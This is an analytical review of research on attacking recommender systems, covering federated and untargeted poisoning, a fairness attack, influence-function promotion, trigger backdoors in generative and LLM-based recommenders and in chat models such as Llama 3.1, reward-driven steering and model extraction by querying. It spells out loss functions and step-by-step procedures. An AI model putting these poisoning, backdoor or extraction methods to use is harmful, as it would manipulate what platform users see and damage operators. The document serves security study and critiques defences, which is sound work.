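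ClusterAttack did much more damage, cutting the hit rate by 31% to 39% across two recommenders and two datasets. These losses are serious, but they do not make a system useless. On the film dataset, the poisoned SASRec still found the right film for 6.55% of users, nearly twice the rate of clean matrix factorisation. On Gowalla, a dataset of visits to places, the poisoned SASRec scored 2.2%, slightly below the 2.5% of clean matrix factorisation.

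UA-FedRec comes closer to that. Its accuracy measure, AUC, is the chance that the recommender scores an article the user clicked above one the user ignored, so guessing would get 50%. On MIND, a dataset from Microsoft's news website, the attack removed about two-thirds of NRMS's advantage over guessing and about three-quarters of LSTUR's. On a second dataset, from a Microsoft news app, it removed about 40% for both. An attacker who knew only a tenth of the MIND articles still lowered NRMS's AUC to 56.0%.

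Most of this damage depends on attackers being able to send invented updates. When Yu and colleagues tried FedAttack in their own setting, it reduced the hit rate by only 5% to 7%. Reversing the labels on the malicious devices made the recommender very slightly more accurate. Yi and colleagues found that FedAttack had almost no effect on news recommenders, and noted that it works only on models that learn a separate vector for each item's ID.

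A fake account on an ordinary platform can enter ratings, but it can't edit the model or get a copy of it. In a federated system, a malicious device gets a copy every time the server selects it. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, the server picks 50 devices per round for up to 6,000 rounds, so an attacker who controls 1% of devices has at least one selected in about 40% of rounds. That gives the attacker thousands of chances to inspect the current model and damage it further. The figures for ClusterAttack and UA-FedRec are good evidence about federated systems, but they probably overstate what the same share of fake accounts could do to a recommender trained in one place.

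### Defences that do damage of their own

All three teams tested standard defences from federated learning, most of which limit the influence of unusual updates. For example, the server can take the median of the updates instead of the average. Krum keeps only the update that most resembles its neighbours, while Multi-Krum keeps several such updates and averages them. Norm-bounding shrinks any update that is too large.

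Some defences reduce accuracy almost as much as an attack does. With no attacker present, taking the median of users' updates reduced the AUC of NRMS on MIND from 66.7% to 56.1%, about the level UA-FedRec reduced it to with no defence. Krum reduced it to 57.0%. Honest users' updates vary widely because their tastes do, so a defence that discards outliers discards many honest updates. When Wu and colleagues plotted the updates their server received, most of the outliers came from honest devices.

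Norm-bounding itself barely changed accuracy and Multi-Krum lowered it by about one point, but neither stopped UA-FedRec, which still reduced NRMS's accuracy to 57.0% with norm-bounding and 60.3% with Multi-Krum. In Wu and colleagues' tests, with 5% of devices malicious, norm-bounding completely stopped the older attacks used for comparison but not FedAttack.

Yu and colleagues had more success with UNION, a defence made for recommenders. Honest devices train the model to spread the item vectors out evenly, and the server discards updates that would bunch them together. Combined with norm-bounding, UNION cut the share of the hit rate lost to ClusterAttack from 31% to about 3% when the attacker controlled 1% of devices, and from 45% to about 6% when the attacker controlled 5%. They also tested an adapted attack that tries to bunch and spread the vectors at the same time, but those aims conflict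 and the attack lost nearly all its effect. This is encouraging, though they tested only one adaptation, which they devised themselves. The results suggest that a large loss of accuracy depends as much on the operator's choice of defence as on the attack.

### Newer recommenders

There is little recent research on untargeted attacks. *A Scenario-Oriented Survey of Federated Recommender Systems* (2025) still gives FedAttack and UA-FedRec as its examples. Research on attacking newer kinds of recommender has mostly studied how to promote chosen items. *Diversity-aware Dual-promotion Poisoning Attack on Sequential Recommendation* (2025) does this for sequential recommenders, and *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026) does it for those built on large language models. *AlignPoison* (2026) does it for generative recommenders, which produce the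 next item much as a language model produces the next word. There seems to be no published test from 2025 or 2026 of how far an untargeted attack lowers the accuracy of any of these newer recommenders, so the best evidence on sequential models is still the 2022 results for BERT4Rec and SASRec.

The likely reason is that few attackers would want to ruin a recommender's accuracy. *Precision Profile Pollution Attack on Sequential Recommenders via Influence Function* (2024) points out that a large drop in performance may reveal an attack, and that only an accurate recommender can deliver a promoted item to a large audience. This counts against the survey's claim that lost accuracy is the first step towards control.

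There is some recent evidence for graph recommenders, which treat users and items as points in a network connected by the users' choices, but it comes from an attack with a different aim.

### Harm that an average can hide

Wang and Ge (2026), in *Fairness Attacks on Recommender Systems*, try to widen the gap in recommendation accuracy between men and women. A program chooses each fake user's gender and picks their items one at a time, and it gets a reward when the gap widens in a surrogate model. The attack uses ordinary fake profiles and needs no access to the target model. They add 180 profiles to MovieLens-1M, about 3% of the number of real users, and 60 to a small dataset from the music service Last.fm, about 10%.

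They test NCF and LightGCN, a graph recommender, and also versions of both whose training penalises differences between men and women. The measure is NDCG, which scores a list by how many of the user's held-back choices it contains and how near the top they are. Their results work out as the following percentage changes, with the overall figure weighted by the number of men and women in each dataset:

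| Recommender | Dataset | Men | Women | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCF | MovieLens-1M | +7% | +5% | +6% |
| LightGCN | MovieLens-1M | −3% | −4% | −3% |
| NCF | Last.fm | −4% | −12% | −7% |
| LightGCN | Last.fm | −10% | −19% | −14% |
| LightGCN, trained for fairness | Last.fm | −11% | −26% | −17% |

An average can hide harm to one group. In the last row, the loss was 17% overall but more than twice as large for women as for men. Before the attack, the fairness training had nearly closed the gap between the two groups, with scores out of 100 of 23.7 for men and 23.9 for women. After the attack, the scores were 21.1 and 17.7.

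In the first row, both groups got better recommendations after the attack, but the gap between them doubled, from 0.09 to 0.18 points. By the usual measure of availability, the attack improved the system. It is debatable whether the attack harmed women, since their recommendations also improved, though less than men's. Wang and Ge count any widening of the gap as a success for the attacker, so they count this attack as one.

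Some of the differences may also be noise, because the MovieLens gaps are tiny, the Last.fm dataset includes only 220 women, and the tables have no margins of error. Wang and Ge report that the attack increased unfairness in the fairness-trained recommenders by an average of 1,260% on NDCG, but that figure is so large mainly because two of the gaps started close to zero, so the drop from 23.9 to 17.7 is much more informative.

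Gender is also the only characteristic they tested. The same arithmetic applies to any minority, such as people who speak a less common language or like an obscure genre. The smaller the group, the less its losses affect the average. If all users started with the same accuracy, and it then halved for 2% of them but didn't change for the rest, average accuracy would fall by about 1%, which an experimenter would probably attribute to chance.

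### What a stored dataset cannot show

The users in these experiments made their choices before the researcher poisoned anything, so they never see the bad recommendations and can't react by searching for something else, rating fewer films or cancelling a subscription. The tests also count a recommendation as a miss unless it matches something the user later chose in the stored data. Someone whose next film was *Alien* might have been just as happy with *Aliens*, so a lower hit rate doesn't necessarily mean a less satisfied user. A list could also keep its hit rate while its other items become embarrassing or offensive, which might drive people away faster than a loss of accuracy would.

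There is even less evidence for the claims about money. Yu and colleagues write that an untargeted attack will lead to severe losses of customers and revenue without an effective defence, and cite Li and colleagues in support. Li and colleagues say only that an attack "could lead to significant economic loss", and they measured changes in predicted ratings, not sales. A 30% fall in hit rate might cost a video service a great deal if most viewing starts from its recommendations, or very little if people mostly search for titles by name. To measure the cost, a platform would have to give some customers poisoned recommendations and others clean ones, then compare how many in each group left.

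## Experiments on backdoors and control

Nguyen and colleagues claim that fake data weaken the recommender, that the weakened model serves as a backdoor, and that the backdoor gives the attacker complete control. They cite no experiment for the last two steps. Other researchers have tested control, though the word can mean pushing a chosen item onto many people's lists, planting hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, or continuing to steer the system by watching how it responds to each batch of fake data.

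### Getting one item onto many lists

In *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems*, Fang, Gong and Liu attack matrix factorisation to get a target item into as many top-ten lists as possible. They focus only on how the target ranks against the items at the top of each list, whereas the 2016 attack by Li, Wang and colleagues changed predictions across the whole rating matrix.

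Hit rate itself is hard to optimise, because a slight change in a fake rating usually leaves every list as it was and gives no hint of which way to go. The attack therefore uses a smooth substitute. For each user, it compares the target with each of the ten items the system currently recommends, and adds up

1 / (1 + e^(−gap / 0.01))

where the gap is the item's predicted rating minus the target's. If the item leads by 0.05 stars, the term is 0.99, and if the target leads by 0.05 stars, it is 0.01. The total for a user is therefore close to the number of recommended items that still beat the target, and the attacker adjusts the fake ratings to bring it down.

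The attack doesn't include every user in this total. It includes the 400 whose own ratings have the most effect on predictions for the target. To find them, it uses an influence function, which estimates how much a prediction would change if one rating disappeared from the training data. The direct way to find out would be to delete the rating and retrain, but one of the test datasets has 504,713 ratings. The influence function needs only the model as it stands:

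1. Calculate how strongly, and in which direction, the rating pushes the model's vectors.
2. Allow for the resistance of all the other ratings, which gives the distance the vectors would move if this one disappeared.
3. Calculate how much that movement would change each user's prediction for the target.

A person's influence is the sum of the changes over all users, added up over everything that person has rated. The optimisation then picks 20 other items for each fake profile. The profile gives the target the highest possible rating and the other items ratings close to their averages, so that it looks ordinary.

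Fang, Gong and Liu tested the attack on ten random targets in each of two datasets, one of music ratings from Amazon and one of business reviews from Yelp. A 0.5% share of fake users means 44 accounts on Amazon and 58 on Yelp. The table gives the targets' average hit rate at 10:

| Attack | Amazon, 0.5% fake | Amazon, 5% fake | Yelp, 0.5% fake | Yelp, 5% fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17% | 0.17% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
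| 2016 attack, aimed at the target | 9.5% | 57.0% | 16.2% | 64.4% |
| New attack, 400 random users | 9.4% | 56.5% | 16.5% | 65.3% |
| New attack, all users | 13.6% | 58.3% | 23.0% | 68.1% |
| New attack, 400 most influential users | 15.2% | 60.2% | 22.6% | 68.1% |
| The same, after the platform filters accounts | 3.4% | 37.0% | 4.7% | 45.0% |

On Yelp, 58 fake accounts put the average target on about 2,600 people's lists, up from about 17. The influence function helped, but the number of accounts mattered far more. At 5%, all four versions of the attack were within four points of one another.

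The small number of ratings per item probably explains much of this success. The average Yelp item has 20 ratings and the average Amazon item fewer than six, so several dozen top ratings would easily outnumber the real ones. The attacker in these tests also knew every rating and all the system's settings. In a further test, the attack still worked when the attacker knew only some of the ratings and had to guess the length of the vectors.

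The last row of the table shows a defence in which Fang and colleagues trained a classifier on 800 fake profiles from the attack and 800 real users, then deleted every account it flagged. They conclude that the attack remains effective, and a hit rate of 4.7% is far above the clean rate. But the filter removed about four-fifths of the small attack's effect on Yelp, though only a third of the large one's. It was helped by training on examples of the same attack, which a real platform might not have.

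This is control over one item that the attacker chose in advance, and it doesn't require a general loss of accuracy. An item that appears in 22.6% of top-ten lists fills only about 2.3% of the places across all the lists, so the attacker could in principle leave nearly all the other recommendations unchanged.

### Behaviour that waits for a trigger

Promotion of this kind is always active, whereas a backdoor in the usual sense does nothing until its trigger appears. Experimenters therefore measure both how often the trigger produces the result the attacker wants and how accurate the model is when the trigger is absent. A good backdoor scores highly on the first measure and matches a clean model on the second.

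*AlignPoison*, by a team from two American universities and Meta, applies both tests to generative recommenders, which identify each item by a short series of codes. In one test dataset, a metal clamp has the codes 193, 239 and 110. The model reads the codes of the items in a person's history and produces the next item's codes one at a time. It extends several promising sequences at once and converts the finished ones into a ranked list of items.

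The attacker picks a popular item as the trigger and an obscure one as the target. Each fake history ends with the trigger followed by the target, so the model learns to predict the target after the trigger. In one example, the trigger was a digital caliper and the target was a clamp. For a customer whose history ended with the caliper, the clean model left the clamp out of its top 50, while the poisoned model ranked it first.

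The team also chooses the one or two items that come before the trigger. It queries the clean recommender to find short histories after which the system would already recommend the trigger, and favours histories made up of often-recommended items.

The table shows results for two sets of Amazon products and for MicroLens, a dataset of short videos. The gain is the target's hit rate in the poisoned model minus its hit rate in the clean model, both measured on the same histories, which all end with the trigger. The ordinary hit rate is how often the top ten contains the item the person chose next, measured on histories that don't end with a trigger.

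| Dataset | Fake share of histories | Target's gain at 10 | Ordinary hit rate at 10, clean | Ordinary hit rate at 10, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial | 0.5% | 36.7 points | 8% | 10% |
| Industrial | 1% | 52.4 points | 8% | 9% |
| Office | 0.5% | 21.5 points | 13% | 15% |
| Office | 1% | 33.9 points | 13% | 12% |
| MicroLens | 0.5% | 23.2 points | 6% | 4% |
| MicroLens | 1% | 23.0 points | 6% | 5% |

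Most of the gain came from the trigger. Injecting histories of random items that ended with the target but left out the trigger never produced a gain of more than 1.3 points. With the trigger added and the items before it still random, the gain at a 1% share was 43.3 points on Industrial and 33.5 on Office. Choosing the earlier items carefully roughly doubled the gain on MicroLens at both shares. On the two Amazon datasets, it helped much more at 0.5% than at 1%.

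On the two Amazon datasets, the attacker got a strong effect with almost no loss of accuracy. On MicroLens, accuracy fell from 6% to 4%, a loss of about a third of the correct recommendations, which the team describes as minor. Because the published figures are rounded, the true loss could be anywhere from about 18% to 46%. The attacker's largest gains came on Industrial, where accuracy didn't fall at all. This is the opposite of what one would expect if control came from lost accuracy, though three datasets are too few to establish a pattern.

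Neither score measures whether the target stays hidden when the trigger is absent. The ordinary hit rate only measures how often people are recommended their own next item, so the target might also be appearing in lists for people whose histories lack the trigger. The team acknowledges that a gain on triggered histories doesn't prove that the effect is limited to them.

It is also debatable whether this is a backdoor. Any customer can trigger it by looking at a popular product, and a recommender that learns "people who look at this caliper go on to look at this clamp" is working as designed, but from the activity of fake users. "False association" might be a better name. The attack only reaches people who have just looked at the trigger, and it doesn't extend easily to more targets. Pairing each trigger with several targets on MicroLens reduced the gain at 0.5% from 23.2 to 20.1 points.

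The team did not study defences systematically, but it ran a standard detector of fake profiles at a setting that wrongly flags 1% of real users. The detector caught between 0% and 1.2% of the injected profiles, about what random guessing would achieve. Limiting queries wouldn't help much unless the limit was very strict. The attack on MicroLens gained 22.5 points with a budget of 100 queries and still gained 18.4 with 20.

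### Triggers in titles, chats and graphs

Recommenders built on language models read item titles, so an attacker can hide a trigger in a title. Ning, Fan and Li do this in *Exploring Backdoor Attack and Defense for LLM-empowered Recommendations* (2025). They add a short string such as "5v" to the titles of some items in the training data and teach the model to recommend any item whose title contains it, whatever the user's tastes. Without the string, the model should recommend as usual.

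This is much closer to a true backdoor than the caliper and the clamp. The attacker knows the string and can promote a new product later by putting it in the title. That would give the attacker real control over which items are promoted, but it requires the ability to edit titles as well as influence over the training data. The string is also visible, so a platform could search for odd fragments that recur in the titles of items it recommends unusually often.

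*AutoBackdoor* (2025) includes a related test on chat models, in which a question about fast food is meant to make the model recommend McDonald's. Ten poisoned examples, 1% of the training set, produced the intended answer 61% of the time in Llama 3.1. With 100 examples, the rate was between 82% and 93% in three models. These models answer general questions and don't learn from a record of many users' choices, so the figures may not apply to a shop's recommender.

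For graph recommenders, Li, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Single-Node Trigger Backdoor Attacks in Graph-Based Recommendation Systems*, use a single fake user as the trigger. The attacker prepares the model during training and later connects the fake user to all the target items, which raises their scores for a chosen group of real users. Training balances three aims:

- The target items should outrank similar items once the trigger is in place.
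- Users and items should otherwise keep their normal positions relative to one another.
- The recommendations should stay accurate.

Li, Jin and colleagues report an effect of about 5% on the system's performance. Their main success figure is harder to interpret because they state it in two ways. In the abstract, the target items reach at least 50% exposure among 99% of the target users, but in the introduction they reach at least half of the target users in 99% of cases. The second claim is weaker, since it would allow nearly half of the target users to see none of the target items.

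The attack also seems to need more access than a fake account normally provides. It trains the trigger together with a recommender, and it generates the fake user's vector directly, although an ordinary platform would compute that vector itself.

In *Trust-GRS*, Mu, Liu and colleagues propose a defence for graph recommenders that changes how the platform trains the model. They argue that these systems are especially vulnerable to fake profiles because they pass information between neighbouring users and items. This may also explain why a single well-placed account can have such a large effect. However, their defence targets conventional attacks with many fake profiles and might not stop a single trigger.

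### Steering by reward

An attacker who could see the effect of each batch of fake data wouldn't need to know how the recommender works. Song and colleagues (2020), in *PoisonRec*, build an attack on this idea using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. The loop works like this:

1. The program chooses a sequence of items for each fake account to click.
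2. The accounts enter those clicks, and the recommender retrains on them.
3. The program receives a reward that reflects how well the target is now doing.
4. It becomes more likely to repeat choices that preceded high rewards, and starts again.

The number of possible sequences is enormous, so Song and colleagues arrange the catalogue as a tree in which every branch splits in two. With 32,768 items, the program can pick one by making 15 two-way choices instead of comparing all the items at once. They tested the attack on eight recommendation algorithms and four datasets, and report good results on various systems about which the attacker knows very little. CopyAttack, a later method described in *Towards Robust Recommendation*, gets its rewards from "spy users", accounts that the attacker uses to see what the system now recommends.

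Of these attacks, the reward loop looks most like control in the everyday sense, because the attacker can correct mistakes and respond to changes. Nguyen and colleagues describe the reward signal as "a back-door into the recommender model". But the signal is there whether or not the recommender has lost accuracy. If anything, the attacker needs a recommender that responds consistently, since the attacker's program would learn very little from the rewards of a nearly random one.

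The practical difficulty is how long such attacks would take. *Towards Robust Recommendation* notes that they learn inefficiently from data and can be unstable. If a program needed 500 rounds and the platform retrained once a day, the attack would take more than 16 months. Each round would also leave fake clicks in the data, so the program would be learning from a system that its own failed attempts had already changed.

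Zhang, Li and colleagues raise a similar objection in *Practical Data Poisoning Attack against Next-Item Recommendation* (2020), which is that an attacker can't make a platform retrain on demand and gets only limited feedback from it. Their attack, LOKI, therefore practises on a simulated recommender and uses an influence function to estimate the effect of each fake sequence without retraining. The attacker then injects the fake data into the real system and relies on it behaving like the simulator. LOKI outperformed earlier attacks on four recommendation models and two datasets. But an attacker who practises on a simulator doesn't watch the real system respond, so the attack becomes a one-off promotion planned in advance. A platform can make the loop much less powerful by retraining on its own schedule and restricting what outsiders can see.

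### Why an attacker would protect accuracy

Someone who controls a recommender usually wants people to keep following its advice. The survey's own formulas reflect this. Nguyen and colleagues write the aim of an untargeted attack as

maximise: error over all ratings

and the aim of a careful promotion as

minimise: error over all ratings + error on the target

where the error on the target is the gap between its predicted rating and the rating the attacker wants it to have. The same quantity, error over all ratings, appears in both with opposite signs. An attacker who spent the first stage maximising it would have to spend part of the second stage undoing the damage.

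Four of the survey's seven authors had already made this argument in 2023, when they helped introduce GSPAttack, a promotion attack on graph recommenders that generates fake users while preserving the relationships between real users and items. In *Poisoning GNN-based Recommender Systems with Generative Surrogate-based Attacks*, Nguyen Thanh, Quach and colleagues (2023) admit that keeping other recommendations accurate "seems counterintuitive", but call it "equally crucial" to a successful attack. They also report that GSPAttack resists various countermeasures. That is hard to reconcile with the survey's claim, a year later, that the attacker gains control by weakening the model.

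Other researchers treat damage and promotion as alternatives. *Reverse Attack* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) trains one surrogate model and uses it to work out separate solutions for availability attacks and targeted attacks. The attacker picks the solution that suits the goal, and neither prepares for the other.

An attack can still reduce accuracy and give the attacker control at the same time. Li, Jin and colleagues examined an earlier attack, AutoAttack, with increasing numbers of fake users on Yelp and Gowalla. They argue that such attacks need many fake users to promote items well, and that having so many also disrupts the recommendations. An observer might conclude that the disruption led to the promotion, when the fake users caused both. Li, Jin and colleagues use a single-user trigger to try to promote items without disrupting other recommendations.

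### The best case for the chain

Damage might make later control easier, for example by narrowing the gaps between items' scores, as Yu and colleagues' ClusterAttack does. A small increase in a target's score could then move it above many other items. But bunching the items together might also make the target harder to promote, because fake ratings that raise its score would tend to raise the scores of the items closest to it.

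Bad recommendations might also drive real users away, which would increase the fake share of those who remain. If half the users in the Yelp data left, 58 fake accounts would make up about 1% of the remaining users instead of 0.5%. In Fang and colleagues' Yelp tests, doubling the share to 1% raised the target's hit rate from 22.6% to 44.2%. But 44.2% of half the audience is about 2,550 people, slightly fewer than the 2,600 the attacker could reach before anyone left. An attacker could therefore gain a larger share of the lists without reaching any more people, though the calculation is rough because losing half the users would also change the rest of the data.

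A fair experiment would give every attacker the same total number of fake accounts. On Yelp, 1% is about 115 accounts, which produced the hit rate of 44.2% when all of them promoted the target. The experimenter could instead use half of them to damage the recommender, retrain it, and then use the other half for promotion:

- A hit rate above 44.2% would show that the damage was worth more than extra promotion.
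- A result between 22.6% and 44.2% would mean that the damage helped, but less than using the same accounts for promotion.
- A result below 22.6% would mean that the damage got in the way.

A comparison group should receive the same number of harmless fake profiles in the first stage, to separate the effect of lost accuracy from the effect of having more accounts in the data. The experimenter would also have to report ordinary accuracy after each stage, because the experiment tests the claim only if the first stage lowers it.

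Even a hit rate above 44.2% would support only the idea that damaging the model makes items easier to promote. To show that the damaged model had become a backdoor, the experimenter would need to find an input that reliably triggers behaviour the clean model doesn't have. For complete control, the attacker would also need to be able to switch the target later to any item and any group of users, without adding more fake data.

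Public datasets and existing attack code would be enough to run most of this comparison, but not to measure the effect of users leaving. It is unclear whether anyone has run it. Fang and colleagues, the *AlignPoison* team, and Li, Jin and colleagues all tested recommenders that were working normally at the start. Their results show that an attacker can gain some control without damaging the system first, but they don't rule out that damage would help.

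## Query experiments on copying a recommender

Replication is the claim that an outsider can turn a surrogate model into a working copy of the real recommender. Researchers test it by querying a recommender, training a surrogate on its answers, and counting how many items appear in both models' lists.

### Learning from the victim's own lists

In *Black-Box Attacks on Sequential Recommenders via Data-Free Model Extraction*, Yue, He and colleagues (2021) try to copy sequential recommenders without any of their training data. They assume the attacker can send the victim (the recommender under attack) any invented history and get back a ranked list of 100 items. The attacker must still choose which histories to send, and random ones look nothing like real people's behaviour.

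Yue and colleagues get more realistic histories from the victim itself. A sequential recommender learns to predict what people choose next, so anyone who keeps following its recommendations builds up a history that a real user might plausibly have. The procedure has four steps:

1. Start an invented history with a random item.
2. Send it to the victim and record the ranked list that comes back.
3. Pick one item from the list at random, add it to the history, and return to step 2 until the history is long enough.
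4. After collecting enough histories, train the surrogate to reproduce the recorded lists.

The lists give the order of the items but not the victim's scores. The surrogate therefore learns from a loss with two parts, which training makes as small as possible:

- **Order:** for each pair of neighbours in the victim's list, max(0, lower item's score − higher item's score + λ₁), averaged over the pairs.
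- **Membership:** for each item in the victim's list, max(0, score of a randomly sampled item − listed item's score + λ₂), averaged over the list.

All these scores come from the surrogate. The margins λ₁ and λ₂ set how far ahead the better item should be.

Suppose the surrogate scores the victim's top three items 2.0, 2.3 and 1.0, in the victim's order, and scores three sampled items 1.2, 0.2 and 0.9. Both margins are 0.5. The second item wrongly scores higher than the first, which adds 2.3 − 2.0 + 0.5 = 0.8 to the order part of the loss. The third scores below the second by more than the margin and adds nothing, so the order part is 0.8 / 2 = 0.40. In the membership part, the first two listed items score above their sampled counterparts by more than the margin and add nothing. The third is only 0.1 higher than its counterpart, which adds 0.9 − 1.0 + 0.5 = 0.4, and the average over three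 items is 0.13.

If the first two scores were swapped, the order part would fall to 0.10. It would reach zero only if the first item's score were at least 0.5 higher than the second's.

### How close the copies come

Yue and colleagues tested the method on film ratings from MovieLens-1M, video games from Steam and beauty products from Amazon. The victims were SASRec, BERT4Rec and NARM, a sequential recommender built on an older kind of neural network. The table gives agreement at 10 when the attacker collects 5,000 histories and the surrogate has the same architecture as the victim:

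| Dataset | Items | Victim | Random histories | Histories from the victim's lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 3,416 | NARM | 60.5% | 74.7% |
| MovieLens-1M | 3,416 | SASRec | 51.6% | 66.2% |
| MovieLens-1M | 3,416 | BERT4Rec | 48.8% | 59.3% |
| Steam | 13,046 | NARM | 64.2% | 72.2% |
| Steam | 13,046 | SASRec | 55.6% | 70.2% |
| Steam | 13,046 | BERT4Rec | 49.0% | 66.7% |
| Beauty | 54,542 | NARM | 51.1% | 42.5% |
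| Beauty | 54,542 | SASRec | 21.3% | 35.7% |
| Beauty | 54,542 | BERT4Rec | 4.3% | 29.1% |

Following the victim's lists raised average agreement from 45% to 57%, though it made the copy of NARM worse on beauty products.

The copies were nearly as accurate as the originals. Their hit rate at 10 averaged about 94.5% of the originals' across both kinds of history. The test was fairly easy, because each model had to pick out the user's actual choice from among 100 random items rather than the whole catalogue.

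On MovieLens, the copy of BERT4Rec trained on random histories agreed with the victim much less than the other copy did, but its hit rate was slightly higher (79.4% against 79.1%). A high hit rate therefore doesn't prove that the attacker has copied a system closely, and a copy that agrees only moderately with the victim can still be useful.

Yue and colleagues attribute the poor results on beauty products to sparse data, since the average user has only nine recorded choices. When they raised the minimum number of choices per user and per item from five to eight, agreement with SASRec rose from 65.1% to 79.1%. But the stricter filter also removes products, and agreement between two models should be higher on a smaller catalogue.

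Knowing the victim's architecture is less useful than it might seem, because an attacker who knew nothing about the victim could use a NARM surrogate. In a separate test that paired each type of surrogate with each type of victim, NARM surrogates reached an average agreement of 59.7%, compared with 54.8% for SASRec surrogates and 47.1% for BERT4Rec surrogates.

Yue and colleagues count each history as one query in the budget of 5,000, but the attacker needs a new list every time the history grows by one item. On MovieLens, where the invented histories are 200 items long, 5,000 histories require about a million lists, roughly as many as there are ratings in the original dataset. However, Yue and colleagues found that the early queries contribute most and that the gains eventually become marginal, so a copy made with fewer queries might be nearly as good.

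### Attacks planned on the copy

Yue and colleagues then used the copies to plan poisoning and profile pollution attacks on the victims. Profile pollution adds items to real users' histories. They scored both attacks with NDCG at 10, which here is 1 if the target item is always ranked first and 0 if it never reaches the top ten. On Steam, profile pollution raised the average score from 0.070 to 0.381.

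They also planned the same attack on the victim itself, which is equivalent to using a perfect copy. With NARM, the attack planned on the stolen copy was 94.8% as effective as the one planned on the victim on MovieLens, 66.2% on Steam and 55.6% on beauty products. A closer copy therefore seems to make pollution attacks more effective.

The results for poisoning were different. Yue and colleagues injected fake profiles equal in number to 1% of users and retrained the victim model. The average score for target items rose from 0.066 to 0.240 on beauty products, but most of the gains on the other datasets were much smaller. The score for popular films in NARM, for example, rose only from 0.202 to 0.205.

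The poisoning worked best on the dataset where the copies were worst. Attacks planned on the victim gave similar results to attacks planned on the copy. Yue and colleagues suggest that the method of generating fake profiles may be the bottleneck. An attacker who wants to poison a recommender may therefore gain little from improving a mediocre copy.

### Copying from public web pages

Few websites let visitors submit an invented history and receive 100 ranked items. In *Reverse Attack*, Zhang and colleagues rely on what ordinary visitors can see. On sites such as Amazon, they start from one product page, record the list of related products, open one of those products, and repeat. On MovieLens, where recommendations depend on a person's ratings, they rate films from their own accounts and record what the site recommends.

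They don't need to know the algorithm, but they assume it is some form of collaborative filtering. Their surrogate gives each item a vector and moves items that appear together closer to each other, with more weight on highly ranked recommendations. It treats the items with the vectors nearest to a given product's as related to that product.

The table shows how much the surrogate's lists overlapped with those on the live sites:

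| Source | Items collected | Overlap at 5 | Overlap at 10 | Overlap at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbnb, Manhattan | 5,000 | 97% | 97% | 96% |
| Airbnb, New York City | 10,000 | 93% | 94% | 88% |
| Airbnb, United States | 50,000 | 83% | 81% | 66% |
| Amazon, books | 50,000 | 78% | 80% | 75% |
| Amazon, whole site | 50,000 | 75% | 74% | 50% |
| NetEase Music | 10,000 | 81% | – | – |
| MovieLens | 5,000 | 73% | 79% | 82% |

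The surrogate did best where the team had collected a large share of the catalogue. The Manhattan sample covered about 25% of the listings there, while the sample from all of Amazon covered about 0.014% of its products.

These figures are higher than those of Yue and colleagues, but they come from an easier test. The team chose its test items from those it had already collected, so a high overlap partly means that the surrogate can reproduce lists it has seen, which a table of the saved pages could also do. Except on MovieLens, the lists show items related to a product and may be the same for every visitor. Copying them is much less of an achievement than copying the part of a recommender that distinguishes between people's tastes.

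The team kept to four requests a minute and reports that no site blocked it. At that rate, collecting a million lists, as in the MovieLens experiment by Yue and colleagues, would take nearly six months. An attacker could use many machines at once, but would then be easier to notice.

For ethical reasons, the team tested the poisoning itself only on stored datasets. The next table shows the share of places in top-ten lists taken by the attacker's target items when the attacked recommender used a common form of matrix factorisation. The bandwagon attack pairs the targets with popular items. In the 2016 attack by Li, Wang and colleagues, the attacker has full knowledge of the data and algorithm.

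| Attack | MovieLens-100k, 1% fake | MovieLens-100k, 5% fake | Amazon music, 1% fake | Amazon music, 5% fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items | 0.9% | 3.9% | 0.9% | 8.7% |
| Bandwagon | 1.5% | 12.4% | 1.3% | 20.0% |
| *Reverse Attack* | 2.6% | 25.4% | 4.3% | 35.9% |
| 2016 attack, full knowledge | 4.8% | 30.6% | 7.6% | 46.4% |

The surrogate roughly doubled or tripled the effect of the bandwagon attack, and at 5% the effect came fairly close to that of an attack with full knowledge. But the surrogate learned from 100,000 sets of recommendations per dataset, which few attackers could collect from a real service. For MovieLens-100k, which has 1,682 films, that is about 60 sets per film.

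### Newer extraction methods

In *A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender Systems*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that the loss used by Yue and colleagues wastes information because it treats a mistake at the top of a list like one at the bottom. They give the item in position j a value of α^(j−1), where α is slightly below 1, and convert these values into weights that add up to 1. The surrogate learns to match the weights as well as the order. The idea comes from the observation in psychology that people tend to pay most attention to the first items in a list.

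Across the same three architectures and three datasets, average agreement at 10 rose from about 57% to 63%. The largest reported improvement, on Steam with BERT4Rec, was from 60.7% to 72.1%. However, Yue and colleagues reported 66.7% for their own method in that test, and the other Steam figures in the comparison match theirs exactly. The 60.7% may therefore be a copying error, in which case the true gain was about five points.

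The psychological explanation is also doubtful. To illustrate the method, Zhang and colleagues give three items weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With the settings they found best, the formula gives about 0.35, 0.33 and 0.31. Raising α from 0.7 to 0.97, which makes the weights more equal, improved agreement. If the surrogate benefited from concentrating on the top of the list, agreement should have fallen.

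The attack on the victim is another case of profile pollution. It chooses plausible items using historical records of which items people chose together, although the attacker is supposed to have no training data. On MovieLens, it raised the target's hit rate by about 2.4% compared with the strongest earlier attack, which is a small gain given the additional knowledge it uses.

They describe an earlier few-shot method (Zhang and Liu, 2024) as an extension of Yue and colleagues' approach that adds a small amount of real data to make extraction more efficient. It suits an attacker who has obtained some real histories. *LLM4MEA* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) addresses the harder case, in which the attacker has no training data, and uses large language models for the extraction.

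### Why poison may not transfer

An attack can work well on the surrogate and still fail on the victim. Suppose fake profiles raise a film's score in the surrogate to 4.41, just above a competing film at 4.40. A victim model with a slightly different design might give the film 4.38 from the same profiles, and the promotion would fail.

Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, call this overfitting to the surrogate. Their remedy, SharpAP, adds a step to the usual two-level problem:

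1. Train the surrogate on the real and fake data.
2. Shift its parameters a short distance in the direction that weakens the attack most.
3. Improve the fake profiles against this shifted model, then start again.

The resulting profiles should depend less on the surrogate's exact parameters. The extra step takes little computing time because it requires computing only one more gradient per round.

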